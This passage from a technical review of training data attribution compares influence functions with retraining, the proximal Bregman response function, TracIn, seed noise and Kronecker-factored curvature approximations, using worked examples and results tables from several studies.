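where ℓᵢ(y) is the loss on example i when the network outputs y. This is the height of the loss at y above the tangent drawn at the old output yˢ. It is zero if the output hasn't changed and can't be negative if the loss is convex in the output, as squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers) are. For these two losses, minimising the divergence amounts to training on the model's own predictions in place of the original labels.

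The middle term has a minus sign, so minimizing the objective favors a higher loss on z, which means unlearning that example. The last term is the damping penalty, which keeps the parameters close to their original values. Without the middle term, the best solution would be to keep the parameters unchanged.

In the example of the mean, with training stopped at 3 and no damping, the PBRF objective is ½(θ − 3)² − ⅛(θ − 10)². Its minimum is at about 0.67, a change of −2.33, while the influence function computed at 3 predicts a change of −1.75. If training had reached 4, the PBRF would give exactly 2, the same as leave-one-out retraining. So the PBRF generalises leave-one-out retraining to models that haven't finished training, at least when there is only one minimum.

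Bae and colleagues then replaced the network's outputs with linear approximations and the loss with a quadratic. The solution to this simplified problem is exactly the damped influence estimate with the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. Many researchers now describe influence functions this way. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the PBRF for language models. *Steering by Influence* (2026) treats estimates that use the Gauss-Newton matrix and damping as the exact influence on the PBRF, rather than as approximations of the effect of retraining.

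### How large the gaps and errors are

To measure the five parts, Bae and colleagues trained each network and then removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. For each removal, the cold-start run repeated the original training and continued for half as long again. The other runs started from the trained parameters and lasted half as long as the original training. Each run used a different objective: the ordinary loss, the loss with the damping penalty, the PBRF objective, or its straight-line version. Bae and colleagues then computed the influence estimate with LiSSA. The size of each part is the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data:

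| Model | Data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Cancer records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected (MLP) | MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Autoencoder | MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| LeNet | MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
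| AlexNet | MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| VGG13 | MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20 | MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer | Penn Treebank (text) | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The gaps combined are far larger than the errors in every neural network tested. The errors are not negligible on the transformer, though, where the linearisation error is about a sixth of the proximity gap. The transformer was a language model with only two layers, so the result is weak evidence about whether the errors stay small in modern language models.

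Two of the gaps may partly reflect how Bae and colleagues ran their experiments. They matched the order of the training batches only for the first part of the cold-start run, so random differences between runs may count towards the warm-start gap. For most of the networks, they also used a learning rate ten times lower for the PBRF, which may have enlarged the non-convergence gap.

A small error in this table also does not guarantee an accurate influence score. Removing one example out of thousands may barely change a network's outputs, so an error of 0.001 could be a large fraction of that change. The correlations are a better test of accuracy.

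### Correlations with retraining and with the PBRF

Bae and colleagues compared the influence estimates with the change in a query's loss under cold-start retraining, warm-start retraining and the PBRF. They used a tenth of MNIST, and the removals were again 20 random examples:

| Network | Cold start (Spearman) | Warm start (Spearman) | PBRF (Spearman) | PBRF (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
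| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The Spearman correlation between influence estimates and cold-start retraining is between −0.08 and 0.12 for all five networks, while their correlation with the PBRF is between 0.52 and 0.99. With only 20 examples, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.4, and LeNet's measured 0.52 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. These ranges are too wide to rank the networks, but the difference between the cold-start and PBRF correlations is too large and consistent to be luck. The 0.99 for the MLP may be a misprint, since another table in the same paper gives 0.91 for what appears to be the same comparison.

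Bae and colleagues removed random examples instead of top-ranked ones, which probably lowered the correlations with retraining. They also made only one cold-start run per removal, so random variation may have hidden some real agreement.

For LeNet, influence estimates have a Pearson correlation of 0.93 with the PBRF, but a Spearman correlation of only 0.52. This is probably because the influence function estimated a few large effects well but put many small effects in the wrong order. The high Pearson correlation therefore doesn't justify trusting the whole ranking for LeNet.

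Bae and colleagues also repeated the comparison using the true Hessian instead of the Gauss-Newton matrix, on four MLPs each trained on a different dataset. The Spearman correlations between the influence estimates and the PBRF were still between 0.71 and 0.88. So the agreement doesn't depend on using the Gauss-Newton matrix, which also appears in the linearized version of the PBRF.

### Subtracting the effect of extra training

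The most encouraging result for influence functions comes from a different test on the same four MLPs. Bae and colleagues continued training twice from the trained parameters, once with all the data and once without the chosen example. They took the difference between the two sets of final parameters and added it to the original parameters. This removes most of the effect of training for longer. The Pearson correlations with the influence estimates were:

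| Data | Ordinary warm start | Extra training subtracted | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Subtracting the effect of extra training helps because the subtraction is applied to the parameters. The query's loss is then measured close to the model whose prediction needs explaining, where the query's gradient is nearly the one in the influence formula. Subtracting the same amount from the query's loss in every run could not change a correlation.

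This is stronger evidence for influence functions than the match with the PBRF, because both runs minimise the ordinary training loss. It suggests that much of the poor agreement in warm-start tests on small networks comes from the extra training. But it is not evidence about cold starts, and Bae and colleagues ran this comparison only on fully connected networks with two hidden layers.

### Depth, width and training settings

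Bae and colleagues also varied the settings of the MLP on MNIST. Changing the depth from 1 to 15 layers had no strong effect on any of the five parts, whereas Basu and colleagues found that deeper networks gave worse estimates. The findings may differ because Basu and colleagues reported correlations with retraining, while Bae and colleagues reported distances between outputs. Depth may also matter in convolutional networks but not in this MLP.

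Widening the network reduced the linearisation error, which fits earlier findings that wide networks behave more like linear models. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five parts. Stronger damping reduced both errors but enlarged the proximity gap. It therefore makes the influence estimate more accurate, but for a quantity that differs more from the result of retraining. Removing a tenth or more of the data sharply increased the linearisation error and enlarged the warm-start gap.

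### A nearby solution without convexity

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) explain the disagreement by following the training run. They first show that convexity matters less than earlier work assumed. Suppose the trained parameters θˢ are a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and the Hessian there is invertible. If one example gets a little extra weight, the new loss has exactly one stationary point near θˢ, and the influence function gives the direction and speed at which that point moves as the weight changes. This holds even if the loss curves downwards in some directions.

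The influence formula relies on the implicit function theorem. If the Hessian is invertible, exactly one small change in the parameters cancels a given small change in the gradient. The formula still works when training is unfinished, but it then gives the nearby parameters at which the leftover gradient stays the same, so the estimate leaves out the effect of further training.

Inverting the Hessian can still be difficult. In Schioppa and colleagues' ResNet, the most negative curvature was about −5, while the regularisation was around 0.0001. Damping would have to exceed 5 to make every direction curve upwards, and would then outweigh the curvature in all the flatter directions. One remedy is to keep only the directions of strongest curvature and hold the parameters fixed along the rest.

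The choice of solver also matters a great deal. In one study, influence scores computed with conjugate gradients, which require positive curvature, had no predictive power in any experiment. Switching to the conjugate residual method, which doesn't have that requirement, fixed this. Bae and colleagues found only small solver errors, but most of their experiments used the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative curvature. Some poor results in the literature could therefore come from using the wrong solver.

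The theorem guarantees that a nearby solution exists, but retraining may not reach it. In the model with parameters a and b, retraining from the start ended at b = 0, even though there was also a solution at b = 1.

### What TracIn leaves out

TracIn follows the training run, but it adds up an example's direct effects as though they didn't interact. If an early step moves the parameters, every later gradient changes too. Schioppa and colleagues worked out the missing term for stochastic gradient descent, a training method that uses a small batch of examples for each step.

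Let θₜ(ε) be the parameters at step t when a training example z has extra weight ε, and let ηₜ be the learning rate. Each step is

θₜ₊₁(ε) = θₜ(ε) − ηₜ [∇Lₜ(θₜ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θₜ(ε))],

where Lₜ is the loss on that step's batch. Write δₜ for the derivative of θₜ(ε) at ε = 0, which is the influence of z on the parameters so far. Differentiating both sides gives

δₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ) δₜ − ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ),

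where I is the identity matrix and Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch loss at step t. The last term is the direct effect of the example at this step. The term with Hₜ carries earlier effects forward and shrinks or amplifies them depending on the curvature. TracIn keeps the direct effects but leaves out the term with Hₜ.

The example of the mean shows the difference. At the trained estimate of 4, the gradient on the 10 is −6 and the curvature is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the recursion becomes

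δₜ₊₁ = 0.9 δₜ + 0.6.

Starting from 0, the recursion gives 0.6, then 1.14, and eventually converges to 6, the value the influence function gave. TracIn's sum grows by 0.6 at every step, reaching 6 after ten steps and 60 after a hundred. So the influence function is the limit of the recursion when training stays near one minimum, while TracIn's sum still includes effects that further training would have undone.

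Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, had already derived a similar recursion for removing an example outright. They imagined a second training run with the same initial parameters and batches, but without the example. Each step after the one where the example is left out multiplies the difference between the two runs' parameters by approximately I − ηₜHₜ. Computing this requires the parameters from every step, and researchers have since looked for less demanding ways to do it.

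### How far two training runs drift apart

If the curvature in the example were −1 instead of 1, each step would multiply an existing difference by 1.1, and a hundred steps would multiply it by nearly 14,000. Neural networks have directions of negative curvature, so a tiny change in the weight of one example could eventually lead to a very different model.

Schioppa and colleagues proved a limit on how far the two runs can drift. Let S be the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Then

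‖θ_T(ε) − θ_T(0)‖ ≤ C ε S (1 + exp(2AS)),

where T is the number of steps, C limits how much the extra weight changes the gradient, and A limits how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. With A = 1, raising S from 1 to 5 raises the limit from about 8Cε to about 110,000Cε. Hara and colleagues had found a comparable problem: for non-convex losses, their bound on the error of the recursion's estimate also grows exponentially.

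Real runs may drift apart much less than the upper limit allows. In the example of the mean, the limit keeps growing as training continues, but the difference never exceeds 6ε. Measurements are therefore needed to show how far real runs drift. Schioppa and colleagues continued training partly trained BERT and ResNet models, each with and without extra weight on 16 training examples. They kept the batch order and all other random choices the same. The distance between the runs grew exponentially in S, quickly at first and then more slowly.

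For BERT, the logarithm of the distance in the slower phase rose by 30 to 130 for each unit of S, depending on the extra weight ε. At the learning rate used to train BERT, 0.00001, the distance would double every 530 to 2,300 steps. If the change in the parameters were proportional to ε, as the influence function assumes, the logarithm would rise at the same rate for every ε.

### Predictions that fade

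Schioppa and colleagues next tested how long influence scores remain useful. They chose 32 training examples and 16 queries, reduced the weight of one training example at a time, and continued training. At every step they computed the Pearson correlation between the original influence scores and the actual changes in loss across the 512 pairs of training examples and queries. They repeated this 25 times for BERT and 9 times for ResNet, with new examples each time.

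For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For ResNet, TracIn's correlation peaked at only about 0.3 and then faded more slowly. The correlation also faded in T5 (another language model) and in a vision transformer trained on the same images as the ResNet. The vision transformer's correlation had a high peak, so ResNet's low peak isn't typical of all image networks. Using three checkpoints for TracIn instead of one did not help. BERT's correlation faded more slowly when the model was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, a widely used method that adapts the step size for each parameter.

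This test changed the training loss far more than leave-one-out would. It subtracted 1/100 of the example's loss from the batch loss at every step, whereas removing one CIFAR-10 image subtracts only 1/50,000 of its loss from the average. If the batch loss was an average, as is usual, the change was 500 times larger. Influence functions are more accurate for smaller changes, so the test probably exaggerates how quickly their predictions lose accuracy for leave-one-out. But if the drift grows exponentially, nine doublings make up for a factor of 500.

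The scores may still contain information about full retraining even if their predictions for single examples fade. Han and colleagues' removal test on BERT suggests that the average effect of a large group of examples can survive.

### Correcting wrong predictions

If influence scores predict the effects of a few training steps, they should help choose the examples to use in those steps. Schioppa and colleagues tested this on queries that BERT or ResNet had classified wrongly. In one method, they took the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction, relabelled them with the query's correct label, and trained on them for at most 50 steps. In another, they trained on the 50 examples that most opposed the wrong prediction, without relabelling them. For comparison, they also relabelled random training examples whose label matched the wrong prediction.

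On BERT, relabelling supporting examples and training on opposing examples both corrected far more predictions than using random examples did. On ResNet, relabelling the supporting examples raised the success rate by only 2% on average and reduced the number of steps by 6%. Training on opposing examples didn't work on ResNet, because only 54% of them had the query's correct label. Schioppa and colleagues suspect that ResNet benefited less because its influence scores were less accurate.

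Most labels in these two datasets were already correct, so relabelling usually made them wrong. The experiment tests whether the selected examples can change a prediction, not whether they caused the mistake. Training on similar examples with the desired label would probably also change the prediction, however they were found, and the comparison with random examples doesn't rule this out.

A smaller experiment comes closer to correcting a cause. Schioppa and colleagues searched a noisy collection of Wikipedia comments for misclassified queries whose highly ranked supporting examples had wrong labels, and found 14 such pairs. They then corrected each label and trained on the example:

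| Example corrected | Average influence score | Average steps to correct the query | Other predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query's own supporting example | 0.91 | 3.0 | 98.1% |
| A supporting example of another query | 0.50 | 5.1 | 96.3% |

Examples with higher scores corrected the prediction on the query in fewer steps and changed fewer other predictions. This is good evidence that the scores predict short-term effects, though 14 hand-selected pairs can't show how often a wrong prediction results from a mislabelled example. It is weak evidence about what originally caused the mistake, because a model trained without the mislabelled comment might have made the same one.

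### Do these replies rescue the method?

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than the effect of retraining, which people usually assume they estimate. Disagreement with retraining therefore does not necessarily mean that influence functions are fragile. Researchers can also test solvers and other approximations against the PBRF without full retraining.

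However, the good match is partly due to how the influence estimate is defined. It is the first-order approximation of the PBRF, so the two must agree if removing one example has a small, nearly linear effect and the solver works. Their agreement can't show that a prediction depended on the example during training. In the model with parameters a and b, the second example's gradient is zero, so the PBRF leaves b at 1 when used to unlearn that example. The influence function also predicts no change, even though the model would never have learned b without the example.

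So if an explanation is supposed to tell us what would have happened without a training example, the PBRF mostly gives a new name to what influence functions measure. It does support a narrower claim about how the finished model would change if pushed to do worse on one example while otherwise staying much the same. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, a later paper by Bae, Lin and colleagues that shares two authors with the original PBRF paper, is more critical. It says that influence functions fail to account for many possible solutions, the tendencies of the training algorithm, and training in several stages.

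Schioppa and colleagues offer a different defense of influence functions, limited to short periods of training. They argue that influence functions should not be judged by retraining from scratch, and that tests should use a small number of further training steps. This is a fair description of what the formula can predict. But changing the test doesn't help someone who wants to know why the model made a prediction, because the model was trained for thousands of steps.

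Schioppa and colleagues object that Bae and colleagues' analysis depends crucially on convexity, whereas their own also covers Hessians with negative curvature. The objection seems too strong, because Bae and colleagues need the loss to be convex only in the network's outputs, which is true of the usual losses even when the training loss is far from convex in the parameters. At the trained parameters, the PBRF's Hessian is the Gauss-Newton matrix plus damping, which is always invertible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* includes a check of this invertibility in its derivation. The PBRF leaves out the negative curvature of the real training loss, which can make two training runs diverge.

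The two papers also seem to disagree about linearisation, though their measurements are probably compatible. Schioppa and colleagues blame the mismatch with retraining on the failure of the first-order approximation, and say that drift between runs drives Bae's linearisation error. Bae and colleagues found almost no linearisation error in most networks, probably because the PBRF penalises any movement away from the trained model, which leaves little drift for a linear approximation to miss. Their accounting would put the drift of ordinary retraining in the gaps instead. On this reading, both papers give the same reason to doubt a single influence score as a prediction of full retraining, because the formula describes the neighbourhood of the trained model and retraining often leaves it.

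## How much of one example's effect is chance?

Training a neural network starts from random parameters and presents the examples in random order, and many networks also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Two runs on the same data therefore end with different parameters and different losses on a query. This difference is often larger than the effect of removing one example, so the result of a single retraining run can be mostly chance. Basu and colleagues' noisy ImageNet measurements are probably an example. Sindlinger and colleagues note that, for this reason, researchers increasingly question leave-one-out retraining as a target.

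### How many runs it takes

Suppose that removing an example raises the average loss on a query by 0.001, and that the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. If we train n models with the example and n without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.05 × √(2/n). To detect the change at two standard errors, we need a standard error of 0.0005, so n must be 20,000. That is 40,000 training runs to detect the effect of one example.

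Pairing the runs can reduce this number. Each run without the example reuses the initialisation and data order of a run with it, so some of the chance variation cancels out. If the paired losses have a correlation of 0.99, 200 pairs are enough. But pairing helps less the further the two runs drift apart during training.

Chance matters even when far more than one example changes. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained networks on random halves of a dataset, with 20 or 40 runs for each half. They divided the variance between runs on the same half by the variance from changing the half. The median ratio across queries was 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 3.43 for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. So on CIFAR-10, the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices)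 typically affected the output more than the choice of which 25,000 images to train on.

The CIFAR-10 ratio gives a rough estimate of the noise in a leave-one-out test. If the effects of single images add up, choosing a random half of 50,000 images produces a variance about 12,500 times the square of a typical image's effect. The standard deviation between runs would then be about 200 times a typical image's effect, compared with 50 times in the illustration. Detecting a typical effect without pairing would take around 340,000 runs on each side. Detecting an effect ten times as large would still take about 3,400.

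Noise also lowers the scores of attribution methods in subset tests. If λ is the noise ratio and each subset gets R training runs, the expected Pearson correlation is multiplied by 1/√(1 + λ/R). On CIFAR-10, perfect predictions would score about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. A low score can therefore come from noisy retraining, although comparing two methods on the same retrained models is still fair. Vary and colleagues estimate λ from as few as two runs per subset and use it to correct the correlation.

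### Rankings that change with the seed

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, tested how much influence rankings depend on the seed. They trained small convolutional networks to tell apart two handwritten digits from MNIST or two letters from a similar dataset, CoMNIST, using 800 to 1,000 training images. For each of 200 queries, they scored every training image on two models that differed only in their initialisation, and correlated the two sets of scores. They also averaged the scores over 20 models with different initialisations and data orders, and compared the averages with those from another 20. The Spearman correlations were:

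| Method | Two initialisations, MNIST | Two initialisations, CoMNIST | Averages over 20 models, MNIST | Averages over 20 models, CoMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TracIn, from checkpoints | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dot product of final gradients | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Cosine of final gradients | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

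Rankings of training examples were almost unrelated between two initialisations, whether they came from influence functions or from leave-one-out retraining. The rankings changed about as much when only the data order or the batch size differed. Karthikeyan and Søgaard concluded that leave-one-out retraining can't serve as a gold standard, and recommended averaging scores over many models.

These tasks were easy, and the networks were 95% to 100% accurate on them. Removing one image probably changes almost nothing in such a task, so this was a hard test of stability. The influence rankings also weren't completely random. On MNIST, the top tenths of the two rankings shared 26% of their images, compared with the 10% expected by chance. This could happen if the same unusual images had large scores in both models but with different signs.

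A stable score can also be wrong. When Karthikeyan and Søgaard planted mislabelled images with a trigger pattern, the averaged dot product of final gradients was highly stable but failed to pick them out on CoMNIST. If the real effect of an example varies between runs, a score that hardly varies can't be an accurate estimate of the effect in each run.

### Attribution scores as random variables

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, argued that we need to know how much an effect varies as well as its average. They treated the effect of each training example on each query as a random variable. To sample it, they trained ten models with the example and ten without, and kept the last five checkpoints of each. They used a t-test to check whether the average effect differed from zero.

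The datasets were small enough to test every pair of training image and query. One had 150 training images from three MNIST classes and 900 queries, and the other had 500 CIFAR-10 training images and 500 queries. When the initialisation varied, the average p-value for leave-one-out effects was 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. When the initialisation was fixed and only the batches were reshuffled, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487, so initialisation caused more of the noise than data order did. Effects were also noisier in larger models. With reshuffled batches on MNIST, the average p-value rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer one.

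These p-values are more useful for comparing settings than for reading as probabilities. If no example had any effect and the test were well calibrated, the p-values would average 0.5, so an average of 0.692 suggests that something is wrong with the test.

In most of their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs with consistent effects, but these were rare. They recommend trusting attribution scores only for such pairs, which are hard to find without retraining. In the MNIST experiment with varying initialisations, the influence scores and the true effects agreed fairly well on which pairs had a large spread, but poorly on which had a significant effect. The average influence scores did not correlate with the average leave-one-out effects.

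### Distributional attribution

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues made the randomness part of the question in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. Instead of asking how one model's output would change without an example, they ask how the distribution of outputs over training runs would change. Let P be the distribution of a model's output on a query when training uses all the data, and Q the distribution when it leaves out example z. The distributional influence of z is

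Δ(P, Q),

where Δ is some measure of the difference. The paper suggests three:

- the mean under P minus the mean under Q;
- the variance under Q minus the variance under P;
- the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance that the outputs must move to turn P into Q.

Suppose the output averages 2 whether or not training includes z, but its standard deviation is 0.1 with z and 0.4 without it. The mean influence is zero, so z would look irrelevant in an average over leave-one-out runs, even though training on it makes the prediction more repeatable. The variance influence is 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15, and if both distributions are normal, the Wasserstein distance is 0.3. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found such a case in a small regression task, where removing one point barely moved the average prediction but sharply increased the disagreement between runs.

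To estimate Q without retraining after z is removed, the method starts with several models trained on all the data and shifts each one by its predicted response to the removal. The prediction comes from unrolling, which differentiates through the training steps, or from an influence function. The shifted models serve as a sample from Q.

They conclude that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Their main test of single removals used a network with three hidden layers that predicted the strength of concrete, and it showed a clear signal only after averaging over many seeds. With several hundred seeds per removal, the correlation between predicted and actual means approached 0.9. They chose the seeds for the original and retrained models independently, so pairing runs by seed can't explain the correlation.

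This is good evidence that single examples have real average effects that a formula can predict. But it comes from one query on a small network, and the formula was unrolling, not influence functions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues connect the two with a theorem. The theorem assumes that the learning rate shrinks suitably, training settles at a local minimum, and the example's gradient has no component in the directions where the loss is flat. Under these and some technical conditions, the unrolled derivative converges to the influence function plus a part that lies in the flat directions. On another concrete network, the correlation between the unrolled derivative and the influence function reached about 0.9 late in training. Influence functions would therefore probably also have predicted the average effects, though less accurately.

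Changes in variance were harder to predict. In tests that each removed a random tenth of the data, only unrolling predicted them well. The subsets with the most influence on the mean overlapped by only 8% to 11% with those with the most influence on the variance, about what would be expected by chance. Noise may explain some of this low overlap, since a variance estimated from 50 runs has a typical error of about 20%.

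*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) also scores examples by uncertainty, but uses a single trained model to estimate how much less certain that model's prediction would be without a given example.

### Influence as a hypothesis test

*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) defines an example as more influential the easier it is to tell whether training included it. In a hypothetical test, a coin flip decides whether to remove the example before training. An observer then sees a measurement from the resulting run, such as the loss on a query, and guesses whether the example was there.

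An observer can make two kinds of error. Let α be the chance of announcing a removal that didn't happen, and β the chance of missing one that did. Lowering α usually raises β, and the curve of the best possible β for each α describes how different the two distributions are. If the curve matches that of two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and μ, a single number captures it:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

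where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The sign of μ records the direction of the effect. With μ = 3 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the observer detects 91% of removals. In the earlier illustration, μ is 0.001/0.05 = 0.02, and the observer detects 5.2%, barely better than guessing.

One number generally isn't enough to describe the effect of removing an example, because the effect can vary between training runs. Panda and colleagues imagine an example A whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and an example B whose removal raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. The average effects are equal, but removing A is better for someone who will retrain once and wants a dependable gain, while removing B is better for someone who will train many models and keep the best. Panda and colleagues argue that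 training avoids this problem because it consists of many similar steps, whose combined curve approaches the bell-curve form. But their theorem combines the evidence from every step, and a user normally sees only the finished model, whose outputs needn't follow a bell curve.

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so the f-INE algorithm estimates it from a single run. At each checkpoint, it compares the query's gradient with the gradient of a random batch that includes the example, and with the gradient of a batch that doesn't. It then measures how easily the two sets of values can be told apart. Both sets come from a model that trained on the example, so the algorithm, like TracIn, doesn't estimate what training without the example would have produced.

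In their largest experiment, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on instructions that included 50 biased ones about Joe Biden and, in a separate test, 50 about abortion. They compared f-INE with LESS, a version of TracIn for language models, over three training runs. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the biased Biden instructions, compared with 44% for LESS. Relative to their average size, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less between runs than LESS's.

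The detection result is useful, but the stability result is weaker than it seems because the algorithm tries many thresholds and keeps the μ that is largest in magnitude. This pushes scores away from zero, so their variation looks smaller relative to the average even if the ranking is no more stable. Panda and colleagues measured stability more directly on MNIST, by the overlap between the sets of examples selected in different runs. Again, f-INE was more consistent than influence functions and TracIn. It also found mislabelled images slightly more often than influence functions did.

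### One trained model, or what training tends to produce?

We should decide what an approximation is supposed to approximate before judging it, as *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) recommends. An explanation can be about one particular trained model, or about what training on such data tends to produce.

To explain one model, we hold its initialisation, data order and dropout fixed and ask how the same run would have gone without the example. On deterministic hardware this question has an exact answer, which the MAGIC method is designed to estimate. However, the answer depends partly on how we remove the example. We could leave a gap in its batch, or fill the gap with the next example and shift every later batch. And if training amplifies small differences, removing an irrelevant example could change the prediction as much as removing a relevant one, and the change would have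 little to do with the example's content.

Averaging over runs removes most of this arbitrariness. The result should also hold for the next model trained the same way, but it may not hold for the model in use. Removing example B, for instance, raises accuracy by 0.1 points on average, though no single run shows a change of 0.1 points.

Nguyen and colleagues mention a compromise that keeps the trained model fixed and treats only the retrained models as random. Ranking examples by the average difference in loss then gives the same order as averaging over both sets of models, because the trained model's loss is the same in every comparison.

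Someone who disputes a particular decision needs an explanation of the model that made it, while someone choosing data for the next training run should care about an example's average effect across runs.

### Which scores survive averaging?

TracIn and the simpler gradient comparisons became more stable when Karthikeyan and Søgaard averaged them over 20 models, but influence functions did not. Influence functions may still have a stable part that 20 models are too few to reveal. If scores from two models have a Pearson correlation of c, two averages, each over k models, should have a correlation of about kc/(1 + (k − 1)c). For influence functions on MNIST, c was 0.008, so averaging over 20 models would give a correlation of only 0.14, and reaching 0.9 would take about 1,100 models. Karthikeyan and Søgaard also inverted the exact Hessian and found that small changes in damping changed the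 scores a lot. With negative curvature, a few huge scores could dominate an average.

Influence scores can be far more stable in other settings. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied tabular models trained on synthetic tasks and compared rankings across seeds and checkpoints. Influence scores had a stability of 0.85 for single tasks and 0.91 for tasks grouped by the process that generated them.

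Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that averaged influence scores match averaged effects. They trained GPT-2 on 1,024 text sequences and chose 50 of these at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out one of the chosen sequences, a total of 2,550 runs. They turned off dropout, and runs with the same seed shared their initialisation and data order. They then averaged both the measured effects and the influence scores over the seeds. Across 487 queries, the mean Spearman correlation between the two averages was 0.40 for their own method, LoRIF, and 0.36 for LoGRA, another method that compresses the gradients.

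The sequences were random, so the result isn't limited to examples with high scores. The true agreement may also be stronger than measured, because the measured averages still contain some noise. But each sequence was about a thousandth of the training data, a far larger share than one document has in a normal language model's training set. A correlation of 0.40 also leaves many examples in the wrong order. Even after averaging over 50 models, these scores are too rough to identify one training example as the main reason for a prediction.

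## Do better estimators fix the problem?

Every influence score for a large network relies on shortcuts, such as an approximate inverse Hessian, compressed gradients, or a few checkpoints in place of thousands of training steps. These shortcuts could cause some of the disagreement between influence scores and the results of retraining. Researchers have tried to reduce this disagreement by measuring the curvature at the trained parameters more accurately and by following the training run.

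### K-FAC and EK-FAC

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix one layer at a time. For the usual losses, this matrix equals the Fisher information matrix. To compute the Fisher matrix, we draw a label from the model's predictions for each training input, take the gradient of that label's log-probability, multiply the gradient by its transpose, and average over the data.

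A layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W to produce s = Wa. If g is the gradient with respect to s, the gradient with respect to W is gaᵀ, so each entry is one part of g times one part of a. K-FAC uses this structure as follows:

1. Ignore all interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own block of the matrix.
2. Within a block, the entry for weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ is the average of gᵢgₖaⱼaₗ. Replace it with the average of gᵢgₖ times the average of aⱼaₗ. The whole block then follows from two small matrices, S (the average of ggᵀ) and A (the average of aaᵀ).
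3. To multiply the inverse by a query's gradient for that layer, rewrite the gradient in terms of the eigenvectors of S and A, divide each entry by the product of its two eigenvalues plus the damping, and transform back.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block has a trillion entries, while S and A have a million each.

The second step treats a and g as independent, which can badly distort the curvature estimate. For example, a layer might have one weight and two equally common cases, one with a = 1 and g = 3 and the other with a = 3 and g = 1. The true curvature is the average of (ag)², which is 9. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of g² and gets 5 × 5 = 25, so without damping it estimates the influence at 36% of its true value. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the average squared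 gradient along each of them, which gives 9 in this example.

EK-FAC still ignores interactions between layers. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, by Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, points out that in convolutional layers EK-FAC also assumes that the derivatives at different positions in an image are uncorrelated and that their statistics are the same at every position.

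Every query uses the same matrices and eigenvectors, so they need computing only once per model. A more accurate inverse doesn't reduce the computation needed to search for influential examples, because each query still requires a dot product with every training gradient.

### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers mostly judge these methods by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the subset test from the earlier GPT-2 experiments. For a query q and M random subsets S₁, …, S_M of the training data, all the same size, the score is the Spearman correlation, across the subsets, between

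average output on q of the models trained on Sⱼ, and Σ τ(z, q) over all examples z in Sⱼ,

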